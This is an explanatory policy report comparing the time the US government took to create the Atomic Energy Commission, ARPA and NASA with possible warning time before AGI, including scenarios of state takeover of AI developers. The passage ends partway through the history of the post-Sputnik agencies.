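# How long governments take to create national security institutions, and how that compares with forecasts of AGI

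## What it means to create an institution, and why the time matters for AGI

When a government decides that a new danger or technology needs its own organisation, it takes months or years to set one up, staff it and get it working. The United States has done this several times for national security. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme after the Second World War, opened in January 1947; NASA opened in October 1958; and the Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003. Each opened 12 to 18 months after the event that prompted it.

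Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, could put a government in the same position. Private companies are trying to build it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may speed up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less, and that a state could use this acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. If a government recognises late that AGI decides military power, can it build an organisation to control AGI before a private company develops AGI?

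Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, are doubtful about late starts. It takes years, they argue, to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, and a government that begins only once the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond in proportion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes a similar complaint about legislation: in the several years that Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. (Amodei runs one of the companies that a government would want to control, and the essay accompanies Anthropic's own legislative proposal.)

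Others expect the state to cope. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely kind of AGI developer to end up with the power of a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can forcibly take control once it is clearly becoming very powerful. The two views are partly compatible. A government can quickly send police and soldiers to occupy an office building, but it needs more time to organise people who can run the systems inside.

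### AGI, takeover and warning

By one of several definitions, AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The researcher Shane Legg proposed the name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that it had already been used, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten cognitive domains and adapts tests designed for people to score AI models, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%.

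The forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on the definition. In one expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A government worried about military power may also care about a narrower capability than these definitions describe. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. That might give a government early warning, or it might mean that the capability it most wanted to control already existed.

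A state takeover happens when a government gains control of the development of AGI through ownership, law or binding contract. Outright nationalisation is the most forceful form. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines this episode. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as on a path of "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually increases its control without taking ownership.

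A trigger is the public event or official finding that starts the period being measured, such as the bombing of Hiroshima, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lead time is the time from the trigger to a named stage in creating a new body. Warning time is the time between the trigger that moves a government to act and the arrival of AGI.

### The stages

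Creating an institution takes several steps, so saying it "took a year" means little unless we know which step was counted as the end. The table below lists seven of them, with dates for an imaginary agency that a country founds after two satellites collide.

| Stage | What marks it | Imaginary agency, months after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public event or official finding starts the clock | 0 |
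| Political decision | The country's leaders commit themselves to a new body | 2 |
| Legal authority | A statute, executive order or directive creates the body and gives it powers | 5 |
| Leader in post | The body's head takes office | 9 |
| Opening day | The body takes legal charge of its people, money and facilities | 12 |
| Full staffing | The body has filled the posts in its plan | 36 |
| Working capability | The body can do the main job for which the government created it | 60 |

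There can be several accurate figures for how long a government took to create an institution, depending on which milestone counts as its creation. A country might pass a law establishing a space traffic agency within five months and open the agency within a year, but need five years before the agency can track every large object in orbit and order operators to move their satellites out of the way.

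Real cases are less orderly. A leader may start work before the law passes, and a body that takes over an existing organization may be able to do its main job as soon as it opens. Some bodies are fully staffed and still cannot do what their founders wanted. The last stage matters most for AGI, but its date is the hardest to establish because no formal event marks it and the body's own officials have reasons to announce it early.

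### What makes one body faster than another

Much of the variation in lead times comes from three choices: whether to create the body by statute or executive order, whether to transfer staff or hire new ones, and whether to give it an existing job or a new one.

In the United States, Congress creates agencies, delegates powers to them and funds them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* explains. This requires work in committees, approval by both chambers and usually some bargaining. A president can avoid most of that process by signing an order, and presidents often do. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) covers the 425 federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Congress created 180 by legislation, presidents created 43 by executive order, and presidential appointees created 172 by departmental order. The other 30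 came from reorganisation plans, which typically took effect unless Congress blocked them within a set period.

The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to poorer countries, shows how far a president can build an institution by executive order before Congress legislates. Members of Congress had proposed the idea before John F. Kennedy took office, and Republicans had dismissed it as a "juvenile experiment". Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order. By the time Congress moved to establish it in law, the agency had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and refusing to fund it had become awkward.

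An agency created by executive order still depends on Congress for money, and it eventually closes if Congress declines to fund it. It may also lack the powers it needs. Franklin Roosevelt used an executive order to create the Fair Employment Practices Commission, which was meant to combat racial discrimination in the defence industries, at a time when Congress would not have passed any civil rights law. The commission could receive and investigate complaints but had no formal power to prosecute, and a bill that would have let it issue cease-and-desist orders never left committee. The order gave the commission weak legal authority immediately, but the commission never had the means to do its whole job.

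Howell and Lewis found that agencies founded by executive order were also smaller and shorter-lived. Among those with their own budget line, the average initial request was $174 million, compared with $4.1 billion for agencies founded by statute. Agencies founded by order lasted 8.8 years on average, compared with 17.6 for those founded by statute, though the count stops in 1997 and so understates the life of every agency that survived beyond then. Presidents may use orders for smaller jobs, so haste does not necessarily explain all of the difference. Even so, a very large and lasting AGI programme would be larger and longer-lived than the agencies presidents have usually created by executive order.

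Presidents used to have a middle route, which was to submit a reorganisation plan. They submitted more than 100 between 1932 and 1984, and these plans created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, among others. The authority to submit them expired at the end of 1984, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, presidents have not had it since.

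Whether staff are transferred or newly hired makes a bigger difference to the later stages. When the government moves an existing organisation into a new body, its staff arrive together on opening day, with desks, salaries and, where the work is secret, security clearances (permission to see classified information, given after a background investigation). New hires arrive one at a time, each after a search, an offer and perhaps an investigation. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, in a crisis "days matter; our hiring system typically takes months." The same study finds that the US government has too few specialists in AI security to handle a national security crisis involving AI. There is no large federal AGI laboratory whose staff a president could transfer to a new institution. The nearest equivalent is the workforce of the AI companies,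 who might not stay after a government takeover.

An institution made up of transferred staff therefore looks like a bigger gain in capability on opening day than it is. It may have thousands of employees but be unable to do anything their previous employers couldn't.

Whether the job is new matters at least as much. An agency that continues existing work inherits procedures, equipment and experienced staff, while one with a new job has to develop them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. The government did not have to create an institution to do this, because the department and the law already existed. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports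 the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has this enormous power without any coherent rules for when to use it, but the lack of rules did not stop the order from working.

Judging whether a model is safe is a much larger job than switching it off, and running the research that produces the next model is larger still. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to evaluate each of the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was unfinished by a deadline. The requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the people and tools to keep pace with every major release. Passing such a law would complete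 the legal stage, but most of the work would remain.

What counts as working capability depends on the form of takeover. A government that only wants to halt a company may already have what it needs, but one that wants to direct AGI research needs new staff for a new job. That combination takes a long time to set up, regardless of which document creates the body.

### The test

A new body arrives in time only if the warning time is longer than its lead time to working capability.

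This test is a minimum. A body that passes it could still lose in court, or the president could prefer not to use it. The test also doesn't measure what existing agencies can do, and they may act while the new one is still being set up.

Warning time is the harder half to think about because AGI differs from the historical cases. Hiroshima, Sputnik and the September 11 attacks each showed the public something that had already happened, and the new institutions dealt with what came next. If the government waits for AGI to arrive before it acts, it will have no warning time, so something has to prompt it sooner. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials choose their triggers in advance, and suggest two: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to drop any plan that assumed plenty of time.

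But someone in government has to be able to see these things. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, which use new systems internally first, and that a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders knowing. They say existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies should report. Forethought argues that a government can step in when a company grows too powerful, but this depends on the monitoring that Chan and colleagues find inadequate.

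The lead time is not fixed either, because the job can change while the government is preparing for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example. Some rules single out powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing when the model answers, so a threshold based on training may miss models it was meant to catch. Faster progress would make this worse. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation of AI research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if the returns to research effort stayed at the levels that past data suggest and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. These are big assumptions that may not hold, and Chan and colleagues list several possible brakes, including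 shortages of computing power and data and research tasks that resist automation. But under anything like these conditions, an agency designed on the day of the trigger would be supervising quite different AI systems by the time it opened.

Governments can also shorten the lead time by doing some of the work before any trigger. Winter and Bullock discuss the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the US government to suddenly recognise the importance of AGI, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, and launch a project modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme. They are not sure he is right, but argue that even such a last-minute project would go better if officials already had good information, qualified people and flexible powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends starting early on designing institutions for new areas of governance, and on teaching decision-makers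 so that they need less time to catch up later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds that an unprepared government is more likely to pass a bad law when it faces public pressure after something has gone wrong. Early work does not use up any of the warning time, but governments have to pay for it while the danger still looks hypothetical.

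## 1939 to 1947: the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner expects a government AGI project to resemble, built the first atomic bombs through organisations that Congress never voted to create. It began with a letter from Albert Einstein that reached President Franklin Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany might be interested. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on 21 October and obtained only $6,000 for research materials.

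Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to create a larger body, the National Defense Research Committee, in June 1940, and it took over the uranium work. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order. Bush ran it too, and it could pay for engineering as well as research. Neither body was equipped to build factories. In the summer of 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Bush told Roosevelt of their conclusion in October. Meade (2016), in *Presidential Executive Order 9816*, dates Roosevelt's authorisation of the bomb to that month and says the job went to the War Department. The Army set up its Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command in September.

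Roosevelt committed himself 24 months after the letter arrived, and it took another 10 months to create a body able to build plants, making 34 months in all. Using executive power spared him a fight in Congress, but this helped little while the country was at peace and nobody knew whether a bomb would work. Once Roosevelt had decided, the Army could draw on construction officers and contracting procedures it already had. It tested a bomb 35 months after creating the District.

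The District was also unusual for a government body because most of the people in it worked for contractors. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* (1972), the official history of the agency that inherited the programme, Groves wanted plants built and running so quickly that private contractors had to do most of the work. Companies and universities ran the government-owned plants, while a small group of officers and civil servants at each site managed the contract, protected secrets and monitored progress.

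### Ten months in Congress

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the trigger for a permanent agency, but some of the preparation began earlier. Before the war ended, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic questions, and Meade notes that it recommended a civilian agency to run the nuclear programme. War Department lawyers had drafted a bill by July. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson therefore had earlier work to build on when they introduced the May-Johnson bill on 3 October, 58 days after Hiroshima.

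May expected to move fast, and his committee at first held a single day of hearings. The bill proposed a part-time commission with very wide powers, on which serving military officers could sit. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were appalled. A history from Y-12, one of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, records that scientists there opposed the bill because it kept nuclear research under military control and they wanted to exchange information freely again. The public regarded the scientists with some awe, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the dispute turned them into political activists. Several legislators took their side, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

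So the process started again in the Senate. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, won the chair of a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy and held daily hearings. He introduced a substitute bill on 20 December, 136 days after the bombing of Hiroshima and 78 days after the first bill. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a government history of the bomb, Groves thought that the new bill's security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a presence, and that bombs should be in military custody. He also objected to full-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would serve part-time.

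The main dispute was over how much influence the armed forces should have in a civilian agency. Truman backed the outline of McMahon's bill in February 1946, and according to ATOMICA, a Japanese encyclopedia of nuclear energy, his support made the bill's lead decisive. But the hearings lost momentum, and two Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin, had to rewrite major sections. Vandenberg's best-known amendment created a Military Liaison Committee, through which officers would follow the commission's work without running it. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House in July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima.

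The argument changed the institution. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would have five full-time civilian commissioners, a general manager, a committee of scientists to advise it and a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. The president would decide at least once a year how much bomb material and how many weapons it should make. Whether the result was worth ten months depends on how much one values civilian control of the bomb, but Congress spent the time on a real disagreement about power that more efficient procedure would not have removed.

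### From signature to opening day

The Act created the commission, but Truman still had to choose its commissioners. He first sounded out David Lilienthal on 20 September, 50 days after signing the Act. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity and development agency, and would accept only if Truman could find someone suitable to carry on the work there. The commissioners' first account of their work, *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, 1947), gives 28 October as the date Truman named all five, though another passage gives 26 October. The Act's full-time rule, which Groves had opposed, then caused a short delay, because it forbade the commissioners to have other jobs and they needed time to give theirs up.

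The commissioners left Washington on 12 November to inspect the Manhattan District and held their first meeting the next day. They spent two weeks visiting the main sites and most of December working out the details of the transfer. The Treasury, the Budget Bureau and the government's auditors had to agree on how the new agency would pay people without interruption. The commissioners arranged for the Army to lend its officers during the transition, and asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) how soon it could begin the background checks that the Act required.

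On 31 December Truman signed Executive Order 9816, which took effect at midnight, so the AEC opened on 1 January 1947, day 513. The order transferred to the commission all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium from which bombs are made), all atomic weapons and their parts, the plants, patents and contracts, and the District's civilian employees. The District's military personnel stayed on loan. If the Army wanted to keep something, it had to ask the commission in writing, and the president would settle any dispute.

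| Stage | Date | Days after Hiroshima | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May-Johnson bill | 3 October 1945 | 58 | 58 |
| McMahon bill | 20 December 1945 | 136 | 78 |
| Senate passes the McMahon bill | 1 June 1946 | 299 | 163 |
| Legal authority: Truman signs the Act | 1 August 1946 | 360 | 61 |
| Truman names the commissioners | 28 October 1946 | 448 | 88 |
| First meeting | 13 November 1946 | 464 | 16 |
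| Opening day | 1 January 1947 | 513 | 49 |
| Senate confirms the commissioners | 9 April 1947 | 611 | 98 |

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 302 days after the first bill was introduced, which was well over half of the time it took for the commission to take over the Manhattan Project. The transfer itself took 49 days from the commission's first meeting, which is quick for an enterprise with sites in thirteen states.

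Some of that speed came from leaving work undone. The commission had asked the Manhattan District for a complete inventory of its property, including secret documents. The Army replied that it had no such inventory and could not finish one in time, so the commission settled for a count of weapons and fissionable material. In July 1947 newspapers reported that atomic secrets had gone missing from Oak Ridge. Lilienthal told Congress that the commission had inherited millions of documents with only a partial list of them, and that many of the missing ones had probably been destroyed without a record. Two Army sergeants had taken secret papers from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, as souvenirs, but that was in March 1946, when the Army was in charge. Several bills to reorganise the commission were already before Congress, and critics used the stories to argue for a return to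 military control.

### Fifty thousand people and a dozen

On its first day, the AEC was one of the larger employers in the country. Lilienthal and colleagues reported that the Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and more than 50,000 contractor employees. Hewlett and Duncan put the transfer to the AEC at more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian employees and 38,000 contractor employees. The counts of direct employees are consistent, but the contractor figures differ by about 12,000, for reasons not given in either source. About half of the civilian and contractor workforce was at Oak Ridge, where the government owned an entire town of 40,000 people.

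Almost all of the commission's initial staff were transferred from the Manhattan District. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, had hired no more than a dozen people for its temporary offices in Washington, where the Manhattan District had about a hundred. The transferred staff were first told to keep doing their jobs exactly as before. That kept the plants running, but the commission had few people who could decide whether they were doing the right things.

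### The fight over Lilienthal

Truman had named the commissioners while the Senate was in recess, so they could take office before senators voted on them. Otherwise, the commission could not have opened until the Senate confirmed them. The Senate members of the joint committee began confirmation hearings on 27 January 1947.

Much of what followed had little to do with atomic energy. Kenneth McKellar, a Tennessee Democrat, had resented Lilienthal since the 1930s, when Lilienthal stopped him from giving TVA jobs to political supporters. McKellar was not on the committee, but the chairman let him question witnesses, and he spent weeks trying to show that Lilienthal had sheltered communists. He asked where Lilienthal's parents were born and whether Russia now controlled the place. Republicans, who had just won Congress for the first time since the early 1930s, objected more broadly that Lilienthal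 stood for the kind of big government voters had rejected. Robert Taft, a likely presidential candidate, came out against him on 21 February.

The committee backed Lilienthal by 8 votes to 1 on 10 March. The full Senate was busy with labour law and aid to Greece and Turkey, and did not begin its debate for another two weeks. Senator John Bricker then moved to send the nominations back to committee and have the FBI investigate the commissioners and their staff. An informal count the night before the vote put Bricker slightly ahead. Vandenberg spoke for Lilienthal on the last afternoon, and the motion failed by 52 votes to 38. The Senate confirmed the commissioners on 9 April.

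Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearings, told the Senate that delay had paralysed the commission, and Hewlett and Duncan write that the hearings took up most of the commissioners' attention for three months. Wilson put off a meeting with national union leaders about labour contracts at Oak Ridge, even though a walkout of a few hours might have permanently damaged the uranium plant there. He also put off any formal decision on a separate personnel system. Regular meetings with the Military Liaison Committee began only in April. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned that important questions about international control of atomic energy were also waiting for the commission.

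The commission still acted before the vote, though, so "paralysed" is too strong. It appointed a panel of labour experts on 3 January and had revised terms with both Oak Ridge unions signed by 17 January. It also chose a director of research, extended contracts and put a weapon-parts plant on double shifts. The scientists on its General Advisory Committee, led by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supplied much of the technical direction that the commissioners could not. Most of the committee had worked on the bomb, while physicist Robert Bacher was the only commissioner with comparable knowledge.

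### Hiring and clearing a headquarters

The Act gave the commission an advantage in recruiting by letting it ignore the civil service rules on hiring and pay when it thought this necessary. It could offer division directors $14,000 a year. Its general counsel, Herbert Marks, earned the same, $4,000 more than an assistant attorney general. Hickenlooper complained that the commission was using an exception meant for special cases to build a separate personnel system.

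Wilson filled some posts quickly. By 15 January he had secured James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Telephone Laboratories and an old college room-mate, as director of research. Marks became general counsel on 23 January, having already done the work for two months. The director of military application had to be a serving officer, so the commission depended on the Army. The Army refused to release the commission's first choice, General Lauris Norstad, and the commission then spent two months negotiating for James McCormack, a younger officer on Norstad's staff.

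The jobs outside Washington were much harder to fill. Lilienthal believed that local managers should make the important decisions, so Wilson needed five strong managers. By late spring he had one, in New York. Several candidates turned down the job at Oak Ridge, which was isolated and troubled, and the $14,000 salary was low for an industrial executive. Los Alamos got its manager in July. Oak Ridge got one in September, only after Hickenlooper agreed to a higher salary at Wilson's request. In the meantime one overworked engineer, Walter Williams, ran most of the field operations. The commission's first choice as director of security declined in late March, and the commission did not fill the post until August.

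The Act also required new employees and everyone inherited from the Army to undergo a full FBI investigation for security clearance. During the war, Groves and other commanders had decided for themselves whom to trust. In its first weeks the commission had no working procedure of its own, so security officers kept using the Army's. On 14 February, Wilson approved a regulation requiring all commission employees, and any contractor employees who would see secret atomic data, to pass a full investigation before starting work. Contractor staff without access to secrets could start at once and have a check of FBI files later.

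The security officer in charge, Thomas Jones, estimated that an investigation would take four weeks. Thousands of forms arrived from the field offices, and the wait soon grew to six weeks or more, which is still short by present standards. Two lawyers whom the commission consulted expected the commission to process 74,000 clearances in 1947 and about 250 of them to turn up damaging information.

Those few cases took up a disproportionate amount of time. The FBI reported what people had said about an applicant, and the commission had to decide whether it was true and whether it mattered. On the morning that the Senate committee voted on Lilienthal, the commissioners met in secret to discuss an FBI file on Oppenheimer, whose brother had been a communist. An employee at the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island was suspended for four months while awaiting a decision. In late July and early August,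 the commissioners personally reviewed 13 cases left over from the Manhattan District, clearing three people, refusing six and postponing decisions on four.

Wilson could avoid part of the delay by hiring people who had worked for the Manhattan District, because they could start without a full FBI investigation if one was impractical. This was sensible, but it meant that the quickest way to staff the new civilian agency was to hire from the military organisation it had just replaced.

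### The stockpile and the plants in 1947

On 3 April 1947, the commissioners went to the White House and gave Truman a short report on what they had found. They had left the number of atomic bombs blank because it was too secret to write down. Lilienthal told Truman the number, and Truman was visibly shocked. The commissioners also reported that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements. The United States had no nuclear weapon ready for immediate use, twenty months after bombing Hiroshima. Figures declassified decades later put the stockpile at 13 weapons in mid-1947.

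Los Alamos was in poor condition. Most of its famous scientists had gone back to universities in 1945. The Department of Energy's *Postscript*, a short history of the programme after the war, reports that the Army concluded the laboratory had lost, at least temporarily, the ability to keep plutonium implosion bombs, the more complex type, ready for use. As a stopgap the Army made more of the simpler Hiroshima type, which wasted scarce uranium. The town had muddy streets, one school and almost no private telephones, which made recruitment harder. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, submitted a full research plan in November 1946, but the new commission had nobody except Bacher who knew about weapons and could deal with it. At the General Advisory Committee's February meeting, members discussed moving the laboratory, and some doubted that Bradbury was eminent enough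 to lead it. They eventually agreed that reviving Los Alamos should be the top priority.

The next worry was plutonium. The Army had built three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make it. Long use had made the graphite inside them swell, bending the tubes that held the uranium fuel and carried the cooling water. Engineers had little experience with reactors and feared that all three might fail within a few years, so in March 1946 the Army shut the oldest one down and ran the others at reduced power. Hanford's chemical plants also wasted uranium while the commission was running short of ore. They extracted plutonium from the used fuel but sent the uranium into underground tanks with the radioactive refuse. Chemists had in mind a process called Redox that would recover both metals, but it still needed a great deal of development.

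Other parts of the system worked well. The gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge, which separated the type of uranium that bombs need, had become steadily more efficient since the war. But the commission had no modern bomb design that could make good use of their output.

Progress was still slow after confirmation in April. In July Williams flew to Hanford to check on a $100 million construction programme run by the contractor, General Electric. The company had about 30 of the 800 technical and advisory staff it needed and had placed no more than 1% of the purchase orders. The site had housing for 5,000 of an expected 23,000 construction workers. In May the Monsanto chemical company decided to stop running the research laboratory at Oak Ridge, and the commission spent the rest of the year looking for a replacement. It chose the University of Chicago in September but changed its mind in December.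 It told the university's representatives on 27 December, when they had come to Washington to complete the arrangements.

### What the wait cost, and what the Army prevented

Some of this decline would have happened under any law. Scientists who had spent the war at a remote site wanted to go home, and many left before even the May-Johnson bill could have produced a working agency. The graphite in the reactors would also have swollen under civilian management.

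The clearer harm from the delay was that nobody had both the authority and the inclination to make long-term decisions. In February 1947 Oppenheimer compared the state of research with a list of opportunities that he and other scientists had drawn up in September 1945. In those seventeen months there had been no real exploration of new weapons, no new reactor and no organised reactor programme. Only the production of radioactive isotopes for research had gone as the scientists hoped. The delay had also directly held back Redox, because the Army was reluctant to pay for research plainly meant for peacetime.

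The transition also left people unsure which rules applied. In March 1947 physicists at Oak Ridge began an experiment with enough uranium to sustain a chain reaction. After an accident killed a scientist at Los Alamos, Groves had ordered laboratories to get written approval for such experiments, so Williams stopped this one. The laboratory's co-director, Eugene Wigner, thought the directors of the commission's laboratories had replaced that order at a meeting in Washington in February. Approval took two weeks. Wigner, who had worked out much of the early theory of reactor design, left for Princeton that summer.

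But things would have been much worse without the Army. Groves at first expected to hand over the project soon after the war, and did little more than maintain the plants and finish what was under construction. By early 1946 he could see that Congress would take much longer, so he started to plan further ahead. Operating contracts at the major sites were about to expire, and he extended most of them to the middle of 1947. When DuPont insisted on leaving Hanford, he persuaded General Electric to replace it. He also improved the housing at Los Alamos, trained an Army battalion to assemble bombs, and started the national laboratories at Argonne and Brookhaven.

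Congress could debate atomic energy legislation for ten months only because the Army kept running the reactors that made polonium for the bombs. Each plutonium bomb needed a small amount of polonium to start its chain reaction, and polonium loses half its strength every 138 days. According to the Department of Energy's history, a halt in production could have made existing weapons useless within months. Polonium made just before Hiroshima would have decayed to about 8% of its original strength by the AEC's opening day, 513 days after the bombing.

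Groves's decisions somewhat limited the commission's choices. He had promised General Electric a government-owned laboratory for atomic power near its headquarters in New York State to get the company to take on Hanford. By 1947 General Electric wanted to spend $36 million on the laboratory, while Hanford, which the commission considered far more urgent, was falling behind. Wilson cut the planned spending to $20 million. Monsanto then cited General Electric's laboratory when it demanded an important reactor of its own, and withdrew when it could not agree on terms with the commission.

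If a government took over AGI development, AI companies would probably be the caretakers during the transition. The Army disliked parts of the McMahon Act, but it was part of the same government as the AEC and kept the plants running for it. A company about to lose control of its main business might be less helpful.

It is hard to say when the AEC reached working capability. It could produce uranium and plutonium on opening day because the same people were still doing the work. But Lilienthal told the Senate that the commission's first responsibility for the moment was to make atomic energy a weapon of war, and by that standard it was not ready in 1947. A reasonable date is the spring of 1948, roughly 32 months after Hiroshima and 15 months after opening day, when it tested new bomb designs in the Pacific that made better use of scarce material. By the middle of that year the stockpile had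 grown to about 50. Requiring a large, dependable production system would give a later date. Hewlett and Duncan describe the 1947 programme as little more than the remains of the wartime one, and date its transformation to the end of 1952.

### The Soviet Union, France and Britain

Other governments created their nuclear bodies much faster. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and a directorate to run the mines, laboratories and plants. France followed on 18 October, 73 days after Hiroshima, when Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique by ordinance. Neither leader had to get a bill through a legislature like the US Congress.

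The British government had to answer to a parliament, but it began atomic work without waiting for a new agency. It announced an atomic research establishment at Harwell in October 1945, and in early 1946 it gave the job of producing fissionable material to the existing Ministry of Supply. Parliament passed an Atomic Energy Act that November, after the work had begun. Britain did not create a separate Atomic Energy Authority until 1954.

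Countries that established atomic programmes quickly in law did not build bombs quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin's decree, despite having stolen American designs and given the project first claim on the resources of a command economy. Britain took until October 1952. France started its first reactor in December 1948 and tested a bomb only in 1960, though for much of that time its government had not decided to build one. These programmes started with far less than the AEC inherited, so they are a poor guide to how long the AEC should have needed. They do suggest that the form of legal authority affects when an institution opens much more than when it can do its work.

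Most of the American delay before the commission opened was political. Congress accounted for the largest part, and Truman added to it by dropping the first bill and then taking 88 days to name commissioners. The practical work of the transfer took seven weeks. The delay was probably easier to tolerate because the Army kept the programme running. If Congress had passed the May-Johnson bill by the end of November 1945, and the remaining steps had taken as long as they did in 1946, the commission would have opened around the beginning of May 1946, eight months earlier.

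After the Atomic Energy Commission opened, the technical work determined how fast it progressed. Had it opened in May 1946, it could have started sooner on Redox and new bomb designs, but it would still have had three damaged reactors at Hanford and a weapons laboratory that had lost most of its best scientists.

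## 1957 to 1960: ARPA and NASA after Sputnik

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 led the United States to create two agencies for space. The defense secretary set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by directive, and it opened 126 days after the launch. NASA needed an act of Congress and opened after 362 days, which was five months quicker than the AEC had opened after Hiroshima. NASA had far more people on opening day than ARPA because it took over an existing organisation of about 8,000.

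The count starts at Sputnik because that was when the public reacted. Officials had known for some time that a Soviet satellite was likely and would probably affect opinion, but this had not prompted the government to create a space agency. *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age* (Portree 1998) reports that the Central Intelligence Agency told the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, in July 1957 that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite as early as September. A 1946 study for the Air Force had predicted that the first satellite would cause repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb, according to a history that the consultants Richard J. Barber Associates wrote for ARPA in 1975.

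### Why Eisenhower moved slowly

President Dwight Eisenhower had some good reasons to stay calm. The United States already planned to launch a small scientific satellite, Vanguard, as part of the International Geophysical Year, an international research programme. His advisers hoped this harmless satellite would help establish the legal principle that spacecraft could pass over other countries without their permission, because they wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit one day. Sputnik set that precedent for them when it crossed dozens of borders and no government protested. Quarles told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

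Eisenhower also worried about money. He thought the Soviet Union hoped to weaken the American economy by provoking one crisis after another so that Washington would overreact with huge military budgets. On 9 October he told reporters that the Russians had merely "put one small ball in the air".

Eisenhower misjudged how the public would react to Sputnik. The rocket that launched it was a long-range missile, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union could now hit their cities with nuclear weapons. His reassurances made him look out of touch. He took one useful step in private on 8 October, when he asked the outgoing defense secretary to have the Army's missile team at Huntsville, Alabama, prepare a rocket as a backup for Vanguard. The order took a month to reach the team.

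The Soviet Union launched a second Sputnik on 3 November, with a dog on board and a payload of 508 kilograms, about six times the weight of the first satellite. Within ten days, Eisenhower had appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and had spoken publicly of a civilian space agency for the first time. The Army had also received its order to prepare a satellite launch. Later that month Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on missiles and satellites, at which 73 witnesses testified.

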